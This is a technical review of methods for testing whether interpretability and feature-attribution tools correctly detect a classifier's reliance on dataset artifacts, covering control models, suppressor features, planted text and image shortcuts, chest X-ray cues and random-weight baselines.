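Suppose a researcher has verified that a Waterbirds classifier relies on the background, then runs an interpretability tool on a picture of a gull over the sea. The tool might highlight the sea, return the word "water", or estimate that the classifier's confidence in "waterbird" would drop by 30 percentage points without the sea. The first output locates the cue, the second identifies it, and the third estimates how much the classifier's output depends on it. A tool can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Highlighting the sea is correct whether the classifier responds to the colour blue, the texture of waves or a flat horizon, but classifiers that rely on these different cues would behave differently on a photograph of a calm grey pond ringed by trees.

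Readers can also easily mistake a high score for a large effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists misreadings that have appeared in published papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features by a rule from game theory, show why this is wrong. For a linear model, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives one common version as β(x − μ), where β is the feature's weight, x its value and μ its average value. A feature at its average scores zero, even if a small change to it would move the output a long way.

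To test whether a tool correctly measures how much a model relies on a feature, researchers can vary that reliance and check whether the tool's output changes with it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) does this by planting a shortcut at four strengths. As the shortcut gets stronger, the classifier's accuracy on clean images falls, so a good tool should assign less importance to the genuine concepts. Scores from the paper's new method correlated with clean accuracy at 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. For TCAV, an established concept-based method, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant.

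### Better than chance

An answer about location needs a chance baseline. If a bird fills 20% of a picture, a map of random importance scores will put about 80% of its weight on the background, so a tool that does the same is no better than chance. A tool that puts 70% there favors the bird, because its average bird pixel gets 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 times the average importance for the whole image, while its average background pixel gets 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 times.

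Dividing a region's share of the weight by its share of the pixels gives its relative importance, where 1 is the level expected by chance. The maximum depends on the size of the cue. A background that fills 80% of the picture can't score above 1.25, but a metal token that fills 1% of an X-ray could score 100. A ratio of 1.2 is therefore nearly perfect for the background but very low for the token. Measures such as precision at k, the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that fall on the cue, also need to be corrected for the size of the cue.

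Random numbers are also a weak baseline, because a method can beat them without using the classifier. An edge detector, for example, will highlight a bird against a calm sea or a watermark against the sky, since both have sharper edges than their backgrounds. If a tool does no better than an edge detector, its map gives no evidence that it has detected anything about the classifier.

### The same picture, a different model

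A more direct check is to run the tool on a control model, which sees the same cue but does not rely on it. Combining two models with two versions of each input gives four cases:

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant model | The tool should report the cue | There is no cue to report |
| Control model | The cue is visible but unused, so reporting it is a false alarm | There is no cue to report |

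Suppose that in the reliant model, the region that holds the cue has a relative importance of 2.0 when the cue is present and 1.0 when it is absent. If the control model gives 1.9 and 1.0, reliance on the cue accounts for only (2.0 − 1.0) − (1.9 − 1.0) = 0.1 of the increase, and the other 0.9 comes from the picture. The reliant model's results alone would have looked like a success. The comparison also needs inputs without the cue, because two networks may treat that region differently for reasons unrelated to the cue.

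In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built an early version of this design. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each of 100 pairings. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appears in every scene, so the object can't help the scene network. They confirmed this by removing the objects, which lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, and raised the scene network's from 94.0% to 95.5%.

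They then measured how much more importance each method gave the object under the object network than under the scene network. They compared the two networks because a method that always returned zeros would pass a test that only required low importance under the scene network. They also compared inputs, counting how often the scene network's map gave a pasted object less importance than the scenery it covered. The two comparisons ranked the methods differently. The plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, scored among the best on the input comparison but poorly on the model comparison.

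Yang and Kim also trained a series of scene networks on data with dogs in one to ten of the ten scene classes. The dog is most informative when only one class has it. TCAV's scores followed the dog's measured importance more closely than any other method's. Yang and Kim tested TCAV on the cue itself, whereas *Hide and Seek* tested it on the genuine concepts that the cue displaced. TCAV may be better at the first task than the second, which could explain why the two papers' results seem to conflict.

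Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) give the most complete version of the four-way comparison in *Feature salience*. They prepared three training sets using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar data to 0.79 on data where the watermark was equally common for both animals.

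The researchers then applied five attribution methods to every network, using each test picture with and without the watermark. The watermarked area had a relative importance of about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever training set was used. Across all the networks, the watermark's presence explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this score, while whether it had been informative or merely common in training explained 2 to 3%. This second effect was in the right direction and statistically significant, but far too small to help someone looking at a single map. The watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

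An earlier study reported that a heat map for pictures of horses highlighted a photographer's watermark, and credited the method with exposing a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues reproduced the highlight, but it also appeared for networks with no such shortcut, which gives reason to doubt the earlier conclusion. They tested only one type of network and left each method's settings at their defaults.

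If a watermark always sits in the same corner, an empty corner suggests "cat", and a network that relies on the watermark may rightly give that corner weight. Varying the watermark's position avoids this problem, and the researchers got equivalent results when they did. The control networks raise a harder problem. A network trained on images where watermarks appear equally often on cats and dogs can't use them to tell the animals apart, but it may still use them to work out what the fur underneath looks like.

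### When the data and the model disagree

A feature that helps a model in this way is called a suppressor. It has no statistical association with the label, but the model can use it to cancel noise in a feature that does. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal that the model should recover and d is unrelated noise. The best linear model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. If s = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the output is 1.

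Whether a tool should report x₂ depends on whether the data or the model defines the correct answer. The data would exclude x₂ because it is pure noise and carries no information about s. The model would include it because the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1. Changing x₂ from 3 to 5 while leaving x₁ at 4 moves the output from 1 to −1, so a counterfactual edit would show that the model relies on x₂ as much as on x₁.

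*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that even the phrase "using a feature" becomes unclear here. In natural data, x₂ changes only when the noise changes. The noise also changes x₁, and the two effects cancel, so the output is statistically independent of x₂. Whether the model uses x₂ depends on whether we imagine changing x₂ alone or changing the noise that feeds both inputs.

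A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, only x₁ carries the label, and both inputs contain noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −cσ₁/σ₂ times the weight on x₁. With c = 0.8, σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 0.5, the weight on x₂ is 3.2 times as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, even though x₂ is useless by itself. Real data may well contain such features. If a disease affects blood pressure, which also rises with age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading, even if the disease is equally common at every age.

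Haufe and colleagues therefore want attribution methods to satisfy a "statistical association property", which means that a method should give a feature significant importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They list popular methods that violate it, including gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and common forms of Shapley values.

A known remedy for linear models is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. This replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the two-input example the output is s, so x₁ scores Cov(s + d, s) = Var(s) and x₂ scores Cov(d, s) = 0. Gjølbye and colleagues extend this to nonlinear models by fitting a linear approximation around one input and applying a similar correction there.

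The remedy creates a problem for anyone testing whether a tool can find artifacts, because an input can covary with the output even if the model gives it no weight. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a related method. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Shapley values that account for correlations between features still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, because it correlates with the features in the model. In a test with dataset artifacts, attributing a prediction to a feature the model doesn't use would be a false positive.

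Chen and colleagues conclude that the right ground truth depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change this model's decision, so the explanation should follow the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little which of several correlated genes one model happened to use. In a simulation with 40 relevant genes out of 1,000, the Shapley values that followed the data recovered more of the relevant genes.

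Testing for reliance on an artifact is closer to the loan case, so a tool that reports a suppressor is not wrong about the model. But a user who sees weight on a watermark may wrongly conclude that the network has learned a shortcut, and try to correct a network that was only removing the watermark from the picture. Users have to read the tool's output together with the counts from the training data, which show whether the cue predicts the label. Control models also need their own reliance check, since balancing the training data does not guarantee that they ignore the cue.

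### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested how suppressors affect attribution methods in a controlled setting. They generated images of 64 by 64 pixels containing tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris, on a noisy background. There were four tasks:

- Linear: a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other.
- Multiplicative: the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it.
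- Rigid: the shape may appear anywhere, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- XOR: both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

Each task came with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and real photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing makes nearby pixels share noise. This creates the suppressors, because a network can use a pixel just outside the T to estimate the noise on a pixel inside it.

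The researchers trained up to three kinds of network on each task and kept the settings where average accuracy reached 80%. They ran sixteen attribution methods on correctly classified images and compared them with four baselines that ignore the network: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. The ground truth was the pixels in the tetromino. For the linear and multiplicative tasks, it included both possible positions, because an empty top-left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right. One score was the share of total importance that fell on the ground-truth pixels. This score does not penalise a method for leaving out some of those pixels, which is sensible because a network may need only part of the shape.

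Many methods did not significantly outperform random numbers or edge detection. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores, and in some settings a simple edge detector beat nearly every method. Explanations also varied greatly between different kinds of networks trained on the same task.

The drop on smoothed backgrounds is difficult to interpret because the benchmark takes its ground truth from the data. In the two-input example, a map that accurately reflected the weights would put half its importance on x₂ and score 0.5. Some of the "false positives" in XAI-TRIS may likewise accurately reflect how the networks cancel noise. Independent noise is a cleaner test, since a background pixel then gives no information about the noise on the shape, and importance outside the shape is harder to defend by either standard.

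### Cues without a location

XAI-TRIS can score maps by location because its cue occupies particular pixels. Abstract artifacts such as lexical overlap often have no specific location. When two sentences use exactly the same words and an NLI model relies on that overlap, the correct region is the whole input because every word is part of the cue. Every possible map puts 100% of its weight there, which is also the chance level, so the relative importance is always 1. A map that highlights every word is correct, but a reader would learn nothing about overlap from it.

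Here a useful answer has to identify the cue, for instance that the model answers "entailment" when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Researchers can check this by using it to predict the model's answers on new sentence pairs, such as those in HANS. This is fairer than comparing the answer's wording with the documented artifact, because "the sentences share vocabulary" and "the hypothesis adds no new words" may describe nearly the same behaviour.

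Changing how images are represented can sometimes give the cue a location. In a second experiment, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues darkened half of their animal pictures and brightened half of their vehicle pictures. This affected every pixel, but they stored each image as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation, so they could measure the share of importance on the lightness channel. Networks trained on these pictures relied heavily on brightness: their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. Yet four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The researchers also had to know that lightness was the cue to choose this representation.

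Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, address cues that people can't see, such as the traces of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. They compare three networks: the suspect network, a control trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the patient's sex. For each network, they divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance and combine the ranks across the test set. If the suspect network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more closely than the control's does, the suspect network may be using the same traces. The comparison can indicate that a cue is spread across the image, a correct answer that a score based on one target region would miss. But the researcher has to supply the "what" by naming sex as the attribute to test.

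### Removing parts

Removing a feature and measuring the change in the output gives a ground truth for how much that feature matters to the network. But blacking out a beak in a photograph produces an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the black patch. *FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, avoids this problem by using computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 species has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and the program can render any bird again without one of these parts. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so the network has seen such images before.

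For each part, Hesse and colleagues record how far the output for the bird's species falls when that part is removed. They then add up the importance that an attribution method assigns to the part's pixels and check whether the two sets of numbers correlate. The approach also works for other kinds of explanation that can be converted into a score for each part.

This treats the model as if it processed each part separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. Suppose the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species. Removing either one changes little, so both get an importance near zero, even though the network could not reliably identify the species with both removed. Another of their measures allows for this by listing every set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species and comparing the explanation with the set it matches best.

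Natural artifacts can be redundant in the same way. Many regions of the chest X-rays reveal the hospital, so covering the metal token might barely change a network's output. A test that removes one region at a time would then wrongly mark a tool as mistaken for highlighting the token.

### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises the more basic concern that a tool may produce a plausible explanation when there is nothing to explain. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

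The equivalent for a neural network is to replace its trained weights with random ones and run the same analysis. The paper collects reports of feature attribution, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and other methods producing plausible results on such networks. In its own demonstration, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations) predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, even from a BERT with random weights. Random layers scramble information about the words without erasing it, so the probe could presumably still detect words such as "terrible".

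The paper proposes a statistical test. Choose a number T that measures how good an explanation is, such as the probe's accuracy. Compute it for the trained network, then for B networks with random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain that information. Much of it is already available in each word's representation before the first layer, so the test measures what the trained layers add.

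This test is a low bar, as the paper says. Random weights are only one possible comparison, and others include shuffling the labels, randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained network. A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, for example when either of two separate pathways is enough to produce the output. In that case, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits rather than an arbitrary one.

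For dataset artifacts, a random network is a much easier control than a trained network that ignores the cue. A tool could easily tell trained weights from random ones and still highlight the watermark in every trained network, including those that ignore it. The same formula works with trained control models in place of the random networks, but with only one control, p can't be lower than 1/2, however clear the difference looks. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls.

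## Do feature attribution methods point to the artifact?

Feature attribution methods are the easiest tools to test on a known artifact, because a researcher can check whether the artifact gets the highest scores. But the methods compute those scores in different ways and often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which one method gives "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest and a fourth gives it a middling score, all for the same BERT classifier.

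### Four ways to score a word

A text classifier first converts each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Let xᵢ be the embedding of word i and f the classifier's output for a label before it becomes a probability. The gradient gᵢ records how fast f changes as each number in xᵢ changes. Four methods account for most of the experiments on text:

- Gradient norm: sᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖. The score is the length of the gradient, so it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's embedding, in any direction.
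- Gradient times input: sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ. This multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results. Researchers who study models' internal components later rediscovered it under the name "attribution patching", as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out.
- Integrated gradients: sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of gᵢ at m points on the straight line from b to x). Here b is a baseline that stands for missing information, such as all zeros or a mask token in place of every word. The averaging deals with cases where the output has levelled off at x, which makes the gradient there misleadingly small.
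- LIME: sᵢ = βᵢ, where f(z) ≈ β₀ + Σβᵢzᵢ. LIME hides random sets of words, records the output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. Each zᵢ is 1 if word i was visible and 0 if it was hidden.

For example, suppose the two-word review "Charming dud" has a nonsense word, "zq", planted in it. Each word's embedding has two numbers, a and b, and the classifier sums 4a − a² + 3ab over the three words. The total is 4, which gives a 98% probability that the review is positive. Setting the embedding of "zq" to zero lowers the total to 0 and the probability to 50%, so the positive prediction comes from the planted word.

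| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | LIME (hidden words set to zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming | (1, 0) | (2, 3) | 3.6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| dud | (1, −2) | (−4, 3) | 5.0 | −10 | −3 | −3 |
| zq | (2, 0) | (0, 6) | 6.0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Three of the methods rank "zq" first. Gradient times input ranks "Charming" first, and a reader would probably believe it, because "charming" is a good reason to call a review positive. This method gives "zq" a zero because making that embedding slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the output, although changing its second number would change the output a lot. The gradient norm finds "zq" but has no sign, so it doesn't show that "dud" has the opposite effect. Integrated gradients and LIME agree here only because each word contributes separately. In a real network the words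 interact, and the two methods usually give different scores.

### Planting words in text

Bastings and colleagues tested all four methods with a six-step protocol:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and decide how it will appear in the text.
2. Insert it into copies of real examples, relabel them to match the shortcut, and add them to the original training data. Build a test set in the same way, with the shortcut in every example.
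3. Train one model on the mixed data and another with the same architecture on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary test examples.
4. Verify that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Run each attribution method on that model to rank the words.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted words.

All three types of shortcut use invented tokens absent from the original data. In the single-token type, one token indicates each label. In the token-in-context type, those tokens indicate the label only when a third token is also present. In the ordered-pair type, two tokens appear together and their order indicates the label. The last two types imitate cues such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where neither number means much alone. The researchers also inserted single tokens from these combinations into ordinary examples, without changing the labels, to keep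 the model from treating a lone token as a cue.

They used two sets of film reviews, SST2 and IMDB, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order, on each dataset. In the step 4 check, models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on every shortcut test set, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the planted words must have supplied the answer. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most 0.6 points.

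Two measures summarise the rankings. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of words in the shortcut. Mean rank is the position of the lowest-ranked shortcut word. Both are averaged over the test examples. In "Charming dud zq", the shortcut is one word, so k is 1. Gradient times input ranks that word second, which gives a precision of 0 and a rank of 2. The other three methods rank it first and score 1 on both measures.

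This table shows the reported precision, averaged over the three datasets. The scores for integrated gradients and LIME come from settings that replace words with a mask or unknown-word token, except in the row marked "zero baseline".

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
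| Mean of the gradient | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, token baseline | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Random rankings score 0.10 or less, so every method is better than chance. But no method is best for both models. The gradient norm is nearly perfect on BERT and among the worst on the LSTM, where its scores of about 0.5 suggest that it typically finds only one of the two words. Gradient times input has nearly the opposite pattern.

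### Why the simplest method worked on BERT

The gradient norm can't show whether a word counts for or against a label, which gave earlier researchers a reason to avoid it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead used the mean of the gradient's components, which keeps a sign. But positive and negative components cancel in a mean, so a gradient of (5, −5) has a mean of 0 even though its norm is about 7. Bastings and colleagues say this choice explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found planted single tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time.

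It is less clear why the norm works so much better on BERT than on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

BERT's design may also explain the failure of gradient times input. BERT adds each word's embedding to others that encode its position and sentence, then rescales the sum to a standard size before the first layer. Changing the length of a word's embedding should therefore have little effect, but gradient times input measures the effect of this change. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline has a similar problem, because every point on its path is a shrunken copy of the same embeddings. On BERT, the two methods have the same precision to two decimals in all nine experiments. Using a mask token as the baseline changes the direction of the embeddings as well as their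 length, and raised precision on single tokens from 0.43 to 0.80.

Other settings also affected the results. Applying integrated gradients to BERT's probabilities instead of its raw outputs lowered precision for single tokens in the toxicity data from 0.69 to 0.27, while using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 made little difference. LIME needed about 1,000 samples. On BERT, it generally did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, perhaps because BERT encounters only the unknown-word token during fine-tuning. A report that integrated gradients did or did not find an artifact is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the settings.

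These results come from one training run per model, and they don't measure false alarms. The protocol uses the second model only to check accuracy. If the gradient norm in BERT is also high for strange tokens that BERT doesn't rely on, a precision of 0.99 would overstate how well the gradient norm detects reliance.

### Retests on newer language models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, come closer to measuring false alarms. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDB reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in just 0.3% of the training data, but swapping in the name associated with the wrong label lowered accuracy from 77% to 44%. They then put either the "negative" actor's name or a random name into each of 1,000 positive reviews and measured how well attribution scores distinguished the actor's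 name from the random ones, a test that a method highlighting all names would fail. LIME did better than integrated gradients, and a new method based on attention heads did at least as well as LIME. The study didn't include the gradient norm, so it doesn't test the main recommendation for BERT.

GPT-2 is small by current standards. On larger models, researchers usually test attribution without a planted cue. For example, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests attribution on models with up to 32 billion parameters by erasing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the correct next token falls.

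Related tests give little support to the plain gradient. *TracLLM* (2025) finds the gradient norm too noisy for tracing an answer to the right passage in a long context. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) counts how many tokens must be masked before a model stops making a particular error. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, needed about two tokens and always succeeded, while the plain gradient sometimes failed. *GrAInS* (2025) finds integrated gradients the most reliable for choosing which tokens to use when steering a model's behaviour. In *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), newer gradient-based scores beat established ones in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations.

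So the advice to use the gradient norm with BERT probably shouldn't be extended to large models. But masking tests provide weaker evidence than tests with planted words, because in a masking test nobody knows in advance which tokens the model relies on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that masked text may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

### Making a classifier depend on the cue

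A model trained on real labels can always use genuine features instead of a planted cue. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) remove that option by changing the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5, those features are useless. They then add a visible feature, such as a watermark, to the images whose new label is positive. Any classifier that scores well above the limit must be using the added feature. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95% by luck is less than one in 10⁴³.

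Zhou and colleagues include in the correct answer every place where a change could have appeared, because the absence of a watermark can be as informative as its presence.

In one study, researchers trained 100 classifiers to distinguish similar bird species, each on images altered in one of five ways: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the importance in their saliency maps should have fallen in the altered region, whatever its size, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. On average, it placed 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image, which is 1.7 times the share expected by chance. The maximum would be 2.5 times.

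The researchers also followed the classifiers during training. As a classifier's accuracy rises, it must depend more on the planted change, so the change's share of the importance should rise too. That share rose clearly for SHAP on watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and planted change.

Researchers ran a similar test on the attention weights of an LSTM trained on beer reviews. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text, and people often read them as explanations. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks reached 97% accuracy, which they could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

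In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review and were chosen at random in the other. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones about 12.6%. Attention was higher on articles than on other words, but it didn't distinguish informative articles from uninformative ones.

Rationale models did better. One component selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone, so the classifier can't use anything the explanation leaves out, though it may ignore some of what the explanation includes. In the simple version of the test, nearly all of these models selected articles almost perfectly. In the harder version, they still selected almost only articles, but the models trained by reinforcement learning included uninformative articles and missed some informative ones.

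At r = 0.5, the planted cue is the only useful information, which makes the ground truth unusually certain but the task unlike most real ones. Zhou and colleagues also raised r towards 1, which made the birds informative again. For a nearly perfect classifier, the rules behind Shapley values imply that the cue should receive at least 1.5 − r of the importance, for example 80% at r = 0.7. SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values, followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other changes.

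### Planted cues in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested similar methods on classifiers that detect an enlarged heart in X-rays. They added three cues modelled on real flaws: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. Each cue appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images and in none of the negative ones.

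The first measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that fall among the 10% highest-scoring pixels in the image. Random scores would give about 0.1. The second is the correlation between the attribution maps for the same X-ray with and without the cue. If the cue changes the classifier's answer, the map should change too, so a low correlation is better.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both. Attri-Net is a classifier that builds a map for each disease and bases its prediction on the maps, rather than adding explanations afterwards. SHAP did extremely well on tags but struggled with the vertical lines, which only Attri-Net highlighted recognisably. Gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation, a filtered version of the gradient, had about the same sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the cue.

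The selection of test images makes it hard to tell whether highlighting a tag is a false alarm when the network was trained without tags. To be sure that the tag mattered, Sun and colleagues kept only X-rays for which adding it reversed the prediction. If adding a tag reverses such a network's prediction, the tag affected that prediction, and highlighting it is correct. Zero is therefore the wrong expected score for these networks.

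SHAP performed well in both studies, but Zhou and colleagues used a gradient-based version, while Sun and colleagues used one that hides patches of the image. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for any particular version of SHAP than it seems.

A method that finds planted tags may also be of little help with real patients. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and applied them to images from Stanford and Hanoi, with no planted cue. Between 47 and 66% of the positive findings were wrong, and they tested whether maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP could reveal which ones. For each map, they calculated the relative importance of the chest area, assuming that a network that relies on other areas is more likely to be wrong.

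Adding the Grad-CAM score to the network's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011 AUC at any hospital. For one network, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, given the same confidence. Chapagai and colleagues point out that for this type of network, a Grad-CAM map is the score for the finding broken down by location, so it can't provide independent evidence about whether the score is right.

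### Comparing whole datasets

*ExSum* (2022) observes that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they mean that it does so whenever the watermark is present. A single attribution map can't establish this. OSCAR, a method by Achara and colleagues, instead compares a suspect network, a control and a sex predictor by ranking image regions for each across a whole test set.

Similar rankings for the suspect network and the sex predictor are not enough, because all three networks may favour the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the control's ranking can account for. It fits one line that predicts the suspect network's ranks from the control's, and another that predicts the sex predictor's ranks from the control's. It then correlates the prediction errors:

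ρ = corr(e_suspect, e_sex)

A corner raises ρ if the suspect network and the sex predictor both rank it higher than expected from the control's ranking. The regions that contribute most to ρ form a map of the suspected shortcut.

Achara and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, mostly with Grad-CAM. For the faces, they trained the suspect network on 4,975 images each of blond women and non-blond men, but 25 each of blond men and non-blond women. The chest X-rays were imbalanced in the same way across combinations of sex and fluid around the lungs. ρ was between 0.76 and 0.97 across all three kinds of image. When the researchers raised the share of rare combinations from 0.5% to 40%, ρ fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces, while worst-group accuracy improved. OSCAR's score therefore fell as reliance on the artifact fell.

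The maps also helped correct the face classifiers. Dampening the regions associated with gender and amplifying those associated with hair raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the same map was shifted to the wrong place, accuracy stayed at about 21%. The X-ray classifiers hardly benefited. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one and fell slightly for the other. This fits the researchers' suggestion that traces of sex are spread across a chest X-ray but concentrated in parts of a face.

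OSCAR's averaging and its control network may explain why its results seem to conflict with those of Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, who found that a watermark's role in training explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in its importance. An effect too small to notice in one map can become clear when averaged over the 1,000 test images that OSCAR used for faces and X-rays. The control network also removes much of the effect of the pictures themselves.

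OSCAR requires two extra networks. It also requires regions to correspond from one image to the next, which they roughly do in cropped faces and X-rays but not in Waterbirds, where the bird can be anywhere in the picture.

### Which cues do the methods recover?

The number of words in a cue affects how well attribution methods find it, some more than others. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in IMDB, but its precision was only 0.35 for the two-word token-in-context shortcut. On the same two-word task, LIME had a precision of 0.77 on BERT but a mean rank of 97, because it often ranked one of the words near the top and the other far down. Someone who read only the top of the list would wrongly conclude that one word is enough to determine the label. The gradient norm on BERT did better on both measures, with a precision of 0.87 and a mean rank of 2.

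For images, a cue's shape can matter as much as its size. Sun and colleagues attribute SHAP's success with hospital tags to the patches it hides. A small tag is likely to fit inside one patch, while a thin line crosses many patches and fills none. The methods also detect a cue's presence more easily than its absence. In the bird experiments, they often highlighted a watermark in positive images but missed the empty space that identified negative ones. LIME works by hiding parts of an image, so it can't easily test the effect of adding a watermark.

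Making an artifact more visible does not reliably make it easier for attribution methods to find. Zhou and colleagues made each change at five strengths, for example by setting the watermark's text at sizes from 7 to 15 pixels, while keeping the region the same. Of the combinations of method and artifact they tested, only SHAP on watermarks improved consistently as the cue became more visible. Where visibility did help, the methods worked least well on the faint cues that people are most likely to overlook without a tool.

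Attribution methods are therefore most likely to recover a compact cue whose presence alone determines the label. Among the documented artifacts, negation words in NLI data come closest to this, and the metal token in chest X-rays is similar. Word overlap fits least well because it is an abstract cue. Bastings and colleagues deliberately left out such cues because a reader could hardly infer even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

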